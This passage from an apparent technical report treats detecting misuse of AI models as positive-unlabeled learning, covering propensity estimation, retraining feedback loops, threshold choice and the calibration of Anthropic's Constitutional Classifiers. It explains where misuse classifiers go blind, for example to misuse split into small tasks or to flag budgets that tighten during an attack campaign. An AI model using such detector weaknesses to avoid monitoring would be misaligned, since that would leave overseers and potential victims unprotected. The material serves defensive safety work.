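The large weight on type B makes the result sensitive to chance and to labeling errors. Even if each type B conversation independently has a 5% chance of a label, the estimate of 5,000 will typically be off by about 300. Ten benign conversations wrongly labeled as type B would add 200 to the estimate.

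A wrong propensity has a larger effect. The implied amount of misuse is multiplied by the true propensity divided by the assumed one:

| Assumed propensity for type B | Implied type B misuse |
|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 |
| 0.025 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 |

Underestimating a misuse type's propensity can inflate the estimated number of cases without limit, while overestimating it can at worst hide most of the type's cases. Bekker and colleagues also expect underestimates to give more biased models than overestimates.

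### Estimating the propensity

The labels don't determine e(x) unless the developer makes further assumptions. A naive score of 0.04 could come from a group that is 80% misuse with a 5% chance of detection, or from one that is 5% misuse with an 80% chance. More traffic from the same source would not show which is correct.

Bekker and colleagues resolve this by assuming that detection depends on fewer features than the true class does. Detection might depend only on whether an account spreads its work over many sessions, while the chance of misuse also depends on the text. The developer can then split the traffic by that feature. Within each part, every misuse conversation has the same propensity, so SCAR methods apply, though they still need one of the earlier assumptions about overlap, such as irreducibility. If the feature matched types A and B exactly and misuse were fully separable, the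 two estimates would be 1,250 and 4,750, which add up to the correct 6,000.

The developer can split the unlabeled traffic only if the feature is visible on every conversation, including benign ones. Splitting also becomes impractical as features multiply. Ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 parts, most with few or no type B labels.

SAR-EM avoids these separate estimates by fitting one classifier and one propensity model to all the data. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses:

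1. The developer trains a naive classifier and uses its scores to fit a first propensity model.
2. For each unlabeled conversation, it calculates the chance of misuse as f(1 − e)/(1 − fe), where f is the classifier's current estimate of the chance of misuse and e is the current propensity.
3. It retrains the classifier with these chances as weights, as in Elkan and Noto's method.
4. It retrains the propensity model to predict labels from the chosen propensity features, giving each conversation a weight equal to its chance of misuse.
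5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until both the fit and the propensities stop changing.

Among 1,000 conversations from the type B group, which is mostly misuse, 40 are labeled. If the algorithm starts with f = 0.8 and e = 0.05, each unlabeled conversation has a 79% chance of being misuse. The 960 unlabeled conversations then count as 760 misuse conversations. Adding the 40 labeled ones makes 800, and 40 / 800 gives a propensity of 0.05 again. But if the algorithm started with f = 0.05 and e = 0.8, it would count 50 misuse conversations in total, and 40 / 50 would keep the propensity at 0.8. Both answers are stable, and only the restriction on which features affect detection can rule one out, because it forces different groups to share a propensity.

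Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight data sets in which 11% to 55% of examples were positive. They added artificial features that determined the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and specified these features to the algorithm. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better overall than a naive classifier and two SCAR methods. The naive classifier sometimes did better than the SCAR methods, which could predict the right number of positives but in the wrong part of the data, producing false positives as well as missing real ones.

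The propensity estimates had a mean squared error below 0.1 on every data set except one, and often close to zero. However, a mean squared error of 0.1 means a typical error of about 0.3, which would be far too large for a type of misuse with a true propensity of 0.05. A developer also has no list of the features that determine detection, although the rules and thresholds of its own detectors would be a good start on one.

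Other methods restrict the shape of the two functions. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the chance of misuse and the propensity both follow S-shaped logistic curves with different parameters. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) notes that such assumptions may still not determine which function is which, since swapping them gives the same product.

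### Using confidence scores

A developer could also obtain the missing factor directly. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each labeled positive comes with a confidence score, r, the probability that an example with its features is positive. A naive classifier estimates the chance of a label, g, so the propensity is g/r. In the type B group that is mostly misuse, this gives the correct propensity, 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05.

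The method uses these propensities to train a ranking and doesn't need π or c. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as they put examples in the right order. But r is different from a reviewer's certainty about a particular case. After investigating an account, a reviewer may be almost certain that one conversation is misuse, even if only 20% of conversations with the same features are. Setting r to 1 in the mostly benign type A group would count all 5,000 conversations as misuse.

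In the main tests, 5% to 20% of examples were positive, and a tenth of the positives were labeled. Some kinds of positives were more likely to be labeled than others. The table shows the average AUC.

| Data set | Naive | Non-negative risk (SCAR) | Ranking method (SCAR) | With confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| Clothing | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
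| House numbers | 0.533 | 0.489 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| Photographs | 0.801 | 0.482 | 0.862 | 0.864 |
| Diabetes records | 0.736 | 0.523 | 0.717 | 0.734 |
| Blood records | 0.541 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.551 |

The non-negative risk did worse than the naive classifier on five of the six data sets, so correcting under the wrong assumption can be worse than not correcting. The new method did best or nearly best on every data set, but its lead over a SCAR method that also trains for ranking was at most 0.017. Most of its advantage over the non-negative risk therefore seems to come from training for ranking.

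The confidence scores in these tests came from a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labeled as positive or negative. A developer with only positive labels doesn't have such training data. In a test on photographs with scores from human annotators, the method did no better than a version that set every score to 1.

### Misuse that detection never finds

All of these corrections require e(x) to be above zero wherever misuse occurs. Suppose the log also contained 1,000 misuse conversations of a third type that detection never finds. None would have a label, so the corrections would have nothing to multiply by 1/e. The labeled set would be the same as if those conversations were benign.

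*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels, even when the data include every relevant feature. A kind of misuse with no labels is an extreme example. A classifier might still catch some of it because it resembles detected misuse, but the developer can't confirm this from the labels. The developer needs information from outside its usual detection process, or an assumption strong enough to replace that information.

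### When misuse changes and benign use stays the same

One such assumption is that benign use has the same distribution in the old and new periods. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, observe that spammers and malware writers adapt quickly to avoid detection, while benign activity changes much more slowly. Under this assumption, their method allows the new misuse to look nothing like the labeled misuse. It needs labeled misuse and unlabeled traffic from the old period, unlabeled traffic from the new period, and the misuse rate in each period.

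In the two-step version, the developer trains a PU classifier on the old data and weights each old unlabeled conversation by its probability of being benign. The weighted conversations approximate a sample of benign use. The developer then trains a second classifier on the new traffic, subtracting the benign part to isolate the new misuse. Another version combines both subtractions in one loss.

For example, suppose a filtered review queue holds 1,000 new conversations, half of them misuse. In the old queue, 10% of benign conversations were long automated sessions, so 50 of the 500 benign conversations in the new queue should be too. If the new queue contains 300 long automated sessions, the other 250 must be misuse, even though no labeled misuse looks like them.

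Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with labeled positives of entirely different kinds from the new positives. In the photograph test, for instance, the labeled positives were cats and dogs, the new positives were planes and cars, and the negatives were deer and horses. The spam test used labeled spam from 2005 and new email from 2007. The table shows the share of new examples that each method misclassified, averaged over 100 runs.

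| Test | Two-step method | Earlier method for shifted data | Non-negative risk | Trained on true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 3.1% | 17.1% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.6% | 18.5% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| Photographs | 11.2% | 33.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |
| Spam, 2005 to 2007 | 25.1% | 34.6% | 40.5% | 0.6% |

In the first three tests, the negatives came from the same classes in both periods. The spam test broke that assumption, because the legitimate email came mostly from the company Enron in 2005 and from a university server in 2007. The two-step method still beat the alternatives, but it misclassified a quarter of the messages, while a classifier with true labels got almost all of them right. When the positives hadn't changed, the non-negative risk did better than the two-step method, with an error of 5.5% on digits against 11.6%.

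In each of these tests, about half of the new examples were positive. But in ordinary AI traffic, even a small change in benign use could hide a change in misuse. Suppose long automated sessions rise from 1% to 1.05% of the log's 9,990,000 benign conversations, perhaps because a new model handles them better. The method would treat all of the roughly 5,000 added benign sessions as new misuse.

The method also assumes that the labeled misuse represents the misuse in the old traffic. If detection has been missing type B, the first step puts much of type B into the stand-in for benign use, and the second step then subtracts it from the new traffic. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest replacing the first step with a PU method that allows for biased labels, which brings back the problem of estimating the propensity.

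Later work extends the approach. *AUC Maximization Under Positive Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, 2024) uses the same three kinds of data to train a ranking model. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that only the positives change, but its method needs a few labeled positives from the new period.

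### How retraining can remove a type from the labels

The developer can create a blind spot itself by retraining a classifier on misuse it found. Suppose the same four groups of traffic appear every month, and the original detectors supply the 4,000 labels for month 1. From month 2, the developer relies on a naive classifier instead. Reviewers read the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations and correctly identify all the misuse among them. After each month, the developer retrains the classifier on the latest two months of data.

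In month 2, the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations are the two type A groups. Reviewers find all 5,000 type A misuse conversations and no type B ones. The first retraining still includes the 250 type B labels from month 1, but type B's share of the labels has fallen by more than half. The same happens in month 3, and the second retraining no longer includes any type B labels.

| Training data | Type A labels | Type B labels | Score for type A, mostly benign | Score for type B, mostly misuse |
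|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 1 | 3,750 | 250 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Months 1 and 2 | 8,750 | 250 | 0.175 | 0.02 |
| Months 2 and 3 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

An ideal classifier now gives a type B conversation with an 80% chance of misuse the same score as a request for a recipe. Weighting can't correct this, because the propensity for type B has fallen to zero. The developer may still think the system is improving, because it now finds 5,000 cases a month instead of 4,000, which raises the overall detection rate from 40% to 50%.

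Fraud detection has a related loop. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a setting in which nobody learns whether a transaction the model flags as fraud really was fraudulent, while the transactions it lets through eventually turn out to be fraudulent or legitimate. An AI developer can review what it flags, but missed misuse may never come to light, so the developer often can't learn from its misses as a fraud team can.

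### Random review and independent tips

The developer can interrupt the loop by reserving some reviews for conversations that the classifier would not choose. Suppose that in month 2 it moves the 1,000 lowest-ranked reviews to a random sample of the next 10,000 conversations, which are the two type B groups. It then finds about 200 fewer type A cases and about 500 more type B cases. It also knows that each type B conversation had a 10% chance of review, so it can give each type B case it finds a weight of 10 without estimating the propensity.

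This works best before the labels fade. After month 3, type B scores no higher than ordinary traffic, so the developer would have to sample from all 9,990,000 remaining conversations. A thousand random reviews would find one type B case about every two months. A small random sample of all traffic is still worthwhile because it gives every type of misuse some chance of detection, but finding cases this way takes many reviews, as the earlier audits show.

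Tips that don't depend on the classifier can find rare misuse with less effort, and can also help estimate the propensity. Suppose user reports and other companies lead investigators to 200 type B conversations, of which the detectors had already labeled 10. The estimated propensity would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 11 to 41. As with the comparison of two detectors, the estimate is too high if tips tend to come from the same cases that the detectors find easily.

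Tips also miss some kinds of misuse. A scam victim may complain, but perhaps nobody will report a researcher working quietly on toxins. Investigators can instead search by who is using the model. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. A search like this can find work that a content classifier allows, but only at the institutions it covers. The developer should store the source of each resulting label, because this kind of search and the classifier have different chances of detecting misuse.

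## Setting the threshold when the hidden rate is uncertain

A classifier that ranks conversations well still needs a threshold, and the best one depends on what the developer does with a flag. Sending a conversation to a reviewer adds a few minutes of work, while suspending an account may cut off someone who relies on it.

Suppose flagging a benign conversation does harm a, and missing a misuse conversation does harm b. If a conversation has a chance q of being misuse, flagging it does an expected harm of (1 − q) · a, and leaving it alone does q · b. Flagging is the better choice when q is above

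t = a / (a + b)

*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) applies this rule to PU learning. The table uses invented judgments of harm to show how much a developer's thresholds might differ.

| What happens to a flagged conversation | Harm of a false alarm : harm of a miss | t |
|---|---:|---:|
| A reviewer reads it | 1 : 99 | 0.01 |
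| A weaker model answers | 1 : 9 | 0.1 |
| The model refuses | 1 : 1 | 0.5 |
| The developer suspends the account | 19 : 1 | 0.95 |

The rule needs the chance of misuse for each conversation, and that depends on the hidden rate.

### How a wrong rate moves the cut

For unlabeled traffic, Bayes' rule gives

chance of misuse = ρ · r(x), where r(x) = p(x) / u(x)

As before, p and u are the distributions of misuse and unlabeled traffic over the features. Under SCAR, the developer can estimate their ratio, r = p/u, from the labeled and unlabeled conversations without knowing ρ. One way is to multiply a well-calibrated naive classifier's odds, g/(1 − g), by the number of unlabeled conversations per labeled one, which is 2,499 in the log.

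For example, suppose the 9,996 conversations that the log's classifier flags fall into two groups. The 3,300 highest-scoring conversations include 3,000 cases of misuse, and the other 6,696 include 1,800. The first group then holds half of all misuse but only 0.033% of unlabeled traffic, so the ratio of its share of misuse to its share of traffic is about 1,515. Multiplying that ratio by the true hidden rate of 0.06% gives a 91% chance that a conversation in the group is misuse. The second group has a ratio of about 448, which gives a 27% chance.

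A developer who assumes a rate ρ′ calculates ρ′ · r(x) instead, which is the true chance multiplied by ρ′/ρ. The developer means to flag conversations above t but actually flags those whose true chance is above

t · ρ / ρ′

With t = 0.5, assuming a rate half the true one raises the cut to 1, which no conversation can exceed. Assuming a rate double the true one lowers it to 0.25.

| Assumed hidden rate | Actual cut | Hidden misuse flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Misses plus false alarms |
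|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.045% | 0.67 | 3,000 | 300 | 3,300 |
| 0.06% (true) | 0.5 | 3,000 | 300 | 3,300 |
| 0.12% | 0.25 | 4,800 | 5,196 | 6,396 |

The shift also affects an ideal classifier trained by unbiased risk estimation with the wrong rate and, like a wrong c, leaves the ranking unchanged. *Robust and Efficient Imbalanced Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Self-supervision* (2022) reports that in tests on photographs, the AUC stayed fairly stable even when the assumed rate was badly wrong. But a classifier with a high AUC can still flag nothing if all its scores fall below the threshold.

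### Who bears the cost

In the first row of the table, the 3,000 misuse conversations in the top group continue, so the classifier does not protect the victims, such as a scammer's targets or the owners of infected computers.

In the last row, much of the harm falls on benign users. The classifier catches 1,800 more misuse conversations than it does at the true rate, but it also flags 4,896 more benign ones. A developer who chose t = 0.5 considers a miss and a false alarm equally harmful. By that standard, using double the true rate is slightly worse than having no classifier.

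Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a cautious threshold can affect users. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes the company as accepting tight limits at launch because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". When the safeguards flag a biology question, a less capable model answers it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered this downgrade, although Fable 5 soon began to answer the question normally.

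*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed these safeguards in August and reduced biology-related downgrades by about 85% in its own tests. The company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, then retrained it and checked that it still identified harmful content. The 85% covers all biology-related downgrades, so it doesn't show how many of the former downgrades were false alarms.

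A policy change can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities. After such a change, a developer has to re-estimate the hidden rate, because some of what used to count as misuse now counts as benign.

### Signs that the rate is wrong

An assumed rate that is too high can produce impossible results. At 0.12%, the calculated chance of misuse in the top group is 182%. The upper limit derived earlier, ρ ≤ 1/r, is about 0.066% for this group. A calculated chance above 100% for a single conversation may only reflect an error in its ratio, but that explanation is less plausible for a group of 3,300.

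Many programs hide this warning by capping probabilities at 1. For instance, the earlier calculation with best bin estimation gave a hidden rate of 0.28%, which would put the calculated chance for both groups above 100%. A program with a cap would report exactly 100%. A developer who suspended accounts only above 95% would then act on all 9,996 conversations, although 52% of them are benign.

There is no such warning when the assumed rate is too low. With an assumed rate of 0.03%, the two groups have calculated chances of 45% and 13%, which look reasonable. High thresholds are especially sensitive to underestimates. At t = 0.95, nothing is flagged if the estimate is only 5% too low.

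The developer can't find the right rate by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest training loss. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* that if the assumed rate is zero, a classifier that calls everything benign gets the best possible loss, so this search can select zero whatever the true rate is.

If SCAR fails, even the correct hidden rate gives the wrong cut. In the earlier example with two types of misuse, detection finds 75% of type A (open requests) and 5% of type B (work split into small tasks). The formula assumes 1.5 hidden conversations per label, but the actual number is one third for type A and 19 for type B. With t = 0.5, the developer would flag type A conversations with as little as an 11% chance of misuse and would never flag type B.

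### When the real rate changes

The hidden rate can also change after the developer trains the classifier. Suppose 500 of 1,000 similar conversations are misuse. The next month, misuse doubles while benign use stays the same, so 1,000 of 1,500 such conversations are misuse. If the developer keeps the old model, the old rate and a threshold of 0.5, the system will flag only conversations that are now at least 67% likely to be misuse.

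Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama's formula gives the correction. When misuse is rare, the threshold on the old scale that matches a 50% chance on new traffic is approximately

old rate / (old rate + new rate)

If the rate has doubled, this is one third. The developer can make the correction without retraining the model, whereas unbiased risk estimation would require retraining. Nakajima and Sugiyama likewise train a model to estimate the ratio without the rate, and apply the rate only when they use the model. Their method can adapt to new traffic even after the training data are gone, which would suit a developer that deletes old conversations.

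The error gets worse if the developer recalculates the ratio using the new unlabeled traffic but keeps the old rate. The assumed rate is then half the true one, and the cut moves from 0.5 to 1.

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama tested what happens when a method is given the wrong rate of positives for the new data. They trained on 500 labeled positives and 2,000 unlabeled examples, with positives making up 70% of the unlabeled set, and tested on data with 30% positives. The table averages the published accuracies over six data sets for the ratio method and for one version of risk minimization. Calling every test example negative would give 70% accuracy.

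| Rate given to the method (true rate 30%) | Ratio method | Risk minimization |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| 70% | 63.2% | 55.0% |

The ratio method lost almost nothing on average when the given rate was 50%, and on four data sets it did better than with the true rate. Errors in the estimated ratio may have partly cancelled the error in the rate. When the given rate was 70%, both methods did worse than a classifier that never flags anything. Even the lowest of these rates is hundreds of times the rate in the log, so the results don't show how large the losses would be for misuse detection.

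### A false-alarm budget on contaminated traffic

A developer can also set a threshold without estimating ρ by limiting the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier flags. For example, it might run the classifier over unlabeled conversations, assume they are all benign, and raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.1% of them.

The flags from unlabeled traffic include hidden misuse:

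flag rate = ρ · true positive rate + (1 − ρ) · false positive rate

In the log, the first term is 0.0006 × 0.8, so correct detections take up 0.048 percentage points of the 0.1% budget and false alarms take up the other 0.052. The developer thinks it flags one benign conversation in 1,000, but it actually flags about one in 1,900.

This mistake protects benign users at the expense of victims, because the developer could lower the threshold without exceeding the number of false alarms it meant to allow. The effect grows with the hidden rate:

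| Hidden rate | Budget used by correct flags at a true positive rate of 80% | Left for false alarms | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 0.0008 points | 0.0992 points | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.008 points | 0.092 points | 100% |
| 0.06% | 0.048 points | 0.052 points | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.02 points | 100% |
| 0.2% | over budget | none | 50% |

If the hidden rate is 0.2%, there is twice as much misuse as the 0.1% flag budget can cover. Even a perfect classifier would have to leave half of the misuse unflagged. The developer would see a flag rate of exactly 0.1% and might conclude that the threshold was working as planned.

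Automatic recalibration can make this worse during an attack. Suppose a large fraud campaign triples the hidden rate to 0.18%. At the old threshold, the flag rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. A system that holds the flag rate at 0.1% then raises the threshold, which makes the classifier less sensitive, and it can catch at most 56% of the misuse.

The developer can fix the budget by having people read the flagged conversations. In a random sample of 1,000,000 unlabeled conversations, the log's classifier flags about 1,000, and reviewers would find that about 520 of these are benign. The developer can then lower the threshold until reviewers count about 1,000 benign flags. This method needs neither SCAR nor an estimate of ρ, and nobody has to read the unflagged conversations. Its accuracy depends on the reviewers, since any misuse they mistake for benign use still counts against the budget.

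The sample has to be large because flags are rare. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers it introduced raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain only about five flags. As in the audits described earlier, an error of about 10% requires around 100 flags, or 100,000 conversations at that rate.

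### How Anthropic calibrated Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic used a budget of this kind for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe several versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the thresholds of the early versions so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT.

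The final version has two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The two scores are then combined to determine which exchanges to flag. Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would be 5,000 flags in ten million exchanges.

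The two stages can have very different thresholds because escalating from the first to the second only uses computing time. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose the first threshold so that the classifier would flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. Hidden misuse in ordinary traffic can't distort this threshold, because it is set on red-teaming examples. But the threshold works only if real misuse resembles the testers' attempts, since the second stage never sees what the first one misses.

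A budget that holds on WildChat may not hold elsewhere:

| Version | Share of WildChat refused | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.1% (second classifier alone) | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | not given | 0.050% |

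The first three versions refused a smaller share of production traffic than of WildChat. WildChat may contain more borderline requests, more misuse, or both, and we can't tell which from these figures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table's first row, which comes from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design.

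None of these figures separates correct flags from false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues use "refusal rate", "flag rate" and "false positive rate" for what appears to be the same measure, and they don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were misuse. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, although the system flagged 0.05% of all production traffic.

For a harm this rare, the difference may hardly matter. Suppose one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon. Ten million exchanges would contain ten attempts. Even if the system caught them all, 4,990 of the 5,000 flags would be false alarms, and the false positive rate would be 0.0499% instead of 0.05%. If real attempts were as common as one in 10,000, up to 1,000 of the 5,000 flags could be correct, so the label "harmless" could be wrong for up to a fifth of them.

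Anthropic hasn't published the real rate. Its rescan of contractor conversations, described earlier, found no clearly concerning misuse among the transcripts that staff read, which is consistent with a very low rate. But contractors may behave differently from the public. The argument also doesn't apply to common kinds of misuse such as fraud, where hidden cases could take up much of the budget, as they do in the log.

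Negligible contamination also means that almost every flag is a false alarm. In the example with ten real attempts, the system would refuse 499 harmless exchanges for each attempt it stopped. That may be reasonable if the alternative is helping someone build a weapon, but it would be hard to justify for spam.

A flag rate averaged over all traffic can also hide which users are flagged most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the flags, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for biology. A developer can set separate flag budgets for such groups, or at least measure each group's flag rate.

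### Testing a range of rates

Instead of relying on one estimate of ρ, a developer can check whether its decisions would change across the plausible range:

1. For each policy and action, the developer judges the harm of a false alarm and of a miss, and calculates t.
2. It estimates the ratio r for groups of conversations with similar scores.
3. It chooses a low and a high value for ρ, using audits and comparisons of detectors, and lowers the high value if a large group's ratio rules it out.
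4. It calculates t/r for each group, which is the hidden rate above which the action is justified.
5. If the answer is the same across the whole range, it can act on it. Otherwise, it reviews a sample from the groups near the cut.

Suppose an audit of the log puts the hidden rate between 0.02% and 0.12%. The top group's ratio lowers the upper end to 0.066%. The next table shows the hidden rate that would justify each action, using the thresholds from the start of this section.

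| Action | t | Top 3,300: justified if ρ is above | Next 6,696: justified if ρ is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human review | 0.01 | 0.0007% | 0.002% |
| Weaker model | 0.1 | 0.007% | 0.022% |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.033% | 0.11% |
| Suspension | 0.95 | 0.063% | 0.21% |

At every rate in the range, human review is justified for both groups, and refusal is not justified for the second group. For the top group, refusal is justified only if ρ is above 0.033%, and suspension only at the very top of the range. A more precise estimate of ρ would therefore help decide whether to refuse or suspend the top group, but it wouldn't change the other decisions.

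Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which the user changes the estimated rate by 10%, 20% and 30% in each direction. They also prove that the extra error from a wrong rate grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake. For rare misuse, a 30% change is too small, because the published estimates described earlier ranged from about half the true rate to nearly double it. In the log, a 30% change would cover only rates from 0.042% to 0.078%, and refusing the top group would look safe at every rate in that range.

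### Reviewing conversations near the cut

A review sample can settle the decision more directly than a better estimate of ρ. If reviewers read 100 random conversations from the top group, they should find about 91 cases of misuse, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. That is well above the 50% needed for refusal, whatever the hidden rate is, but not enough to justify suspending every account in the group without further checks.

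The result also gives an estimate of the hidden rate, since 0.91 / 1,515 is about 0.06%. The developer can repeat the calculation for the second group. Reviewers should find about 27 cases in 100 there, and 0.27 / 448 is also about 0.06%. If the two groups gave very different rates, either the ratios would be wrong or detection would be catching some kinds of misuse more often than others.

The developer should stop flagging where the chance of misuse falls below t, even if the average over all flags is still higher. The sample should therefore come from conversations just above and just below the proposed threshold. At the log's usual threshold, 48% of all flags are correct, which is close to t = 0.5, but only 27% of the second group, which includes the flags nearest the threshold, is misuse.

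This kind of review works less well for very low thresholds. Near a threshold of 0.01, a sample of 100 conversations contains about one case of misuse, so finding 25 would take about 2,500 reviews. A developer guarding against a rare catastrophe may have to set such a threshold mainly by how many false alarms it can tolerate.

A model has to answer or refuse within seconds, so the developer can only review conversations afterward and adjust the threshold for future ones. A ban can usually wait until someone has read the conversation and the rest of the account. Reading all 3,300 conversations in the top group would take 110 hours at two minutes each. Careful reviewers could clear most of the 300 benign ones before their users lost access.

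## Measuring performance without confirmed benign examples

An ordinary test compares a classifier's flags with the true class of every example. A developer with PU data has confirmed misuse but no representative set of benign conversations, so it cannot count false alarms. It can still measure some aspects of performance directly, and it can work out others if it knows the hidden rate ρ.

### What the labels and flags give directly

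Under SCAR, held-out labeled misuse gives the true positive rate, which is 80% in the log. The unlabeled traffic gives the flag rate, which is 0.1%. The formulas from earlier sections then give precision and the false positive rate for any assumed ρ:

precision = ρ · true positive rate / flag rate

false positive rate = (flag rate − ρ · true positive rate) / (1 − ρ)

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* derives both results, though it uses α for the hidden rate and ρ for precision. The table applies both results to the log.

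| Assumed hidden rate | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03% | 0.076% | 7,600 | 24% |
| 0.06% | 0.052% | 5,200 | 48% |
| 0.12% | 0.004% | 400 | 96% |

Precision is proportional to ρ, so any error in ρ causes the same percentage error in precision. Sampling error matters much less. If the developer tests the classifier on 1,000 independent labeled conversations and it flags 800, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate is about 77.5% to 82.5%. At ρ = 0.06%, that puts precision between 46.5% and 49.5%.

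Accuracy and the F1 score also depend on ρ. But the developer can compare the precision of two classifiers without knowing ρ, because it is the same for both. If a second classifier also catches 80% of misuse but flags only 0.08% of unlabeled traffic, its precision is 1.25 times that of the first.

Standard software can't make this correction by itself. It treats unlabeled conversations as benign, so the precision it reports depends on how many unlabeled conversations are in the test. With 1,000 labeled conversations and 1,000,000 unlabeled ones, the log's classifier flags 800 labeled and about 1,000 unlabeled conversations, for a reported precision of 44%. With only 100,000 unlabeled conversations, it flags the same 800 labeled ones but about 100 unlabeled ones, and the reported precision rises to 89%. To recover the true precision, the developer divides the number of labeled flags by the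 number of unlabeled flags, then multiplies by the number of unlabeled conversations per labeled one and by ρ. With ρ = 0.0006, both tests give 48% (0.8 × 1,000 × 0.0006 for the first and 8 × 100 × 0.0006 for the second).

### When the developer knows only a range

Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, extend this reasoning to any measure based on counts of correct and incorrect predictions. Under SCAR, the only unknown is the share of positives in the unlabeled set, so bounding that share also bounds performance.

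Suppose an audit and the upper limit described earlier leave the log's hidden rate, ρ, between 0.02% and 0.066%. As ρ rises, precision rises and the false positive rate falls, so the developer only has to calculate each at the two ends of the range. Precision is between 16% and 53%, and the false positive rate is between 0.047% and 0.084%. Allowing for sampling error in the true positive rate widens the range for precision only slightly, to between 15.5% and 54.5%.

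These limits do not hold if the classifier is worse at catching hidden misuse than labeled misuse. If it catches only half of the hidden misuse, the range for precision becomes 10% to 33%. Without the SCAR assumption, the developer needs a range for the true positive rate as well as for ρ.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Some labeled conversations may be benign. If a share β of the labels is correct, *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives the true positive rate as

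((1 − ρ) · share of labels flagged − (1 − β) · flag rate) / (β − ρ)

When misuse is rare, this is close to the share of labeled conversations that the classifier flags, divided by β. In the earlier example, where 200 of the 4,000 labeled conversations are random benign ones, the classifier flags 76% of the 4,000, and 0.76 / 0.95 gives the true value of 80%.

The formula assumes that the wrong labels are a random sample of benign use. If they instead come from security professionals whose conversations look like attacks, the classifier may flag 80% of them, the same share as for real misuse. The measured 80% is then already correct, but the formula raises it to 84%. The developer would do better to remove the wrong labels than to correct for them.

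### What AUC measures

AUC, the chance that a random misuse conversation outscores a random benign one, normally requires a benign sample. The developer has to compare labeled misuse with unlabeled traffic instead. With probability 1 − ρ, the unlabeled conversation is benign, and the labeled one wins as often as the true AUC says it should. With probability ρ, both conversations are misuse. Under SCAR, neither has an advantage, so the labeled one wins half the time. Therefore

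measured AUC = (1 − ρ) · true AUC + ρ/2

true AUC = (measured AUC − ρ/2) / (1 − ρ)

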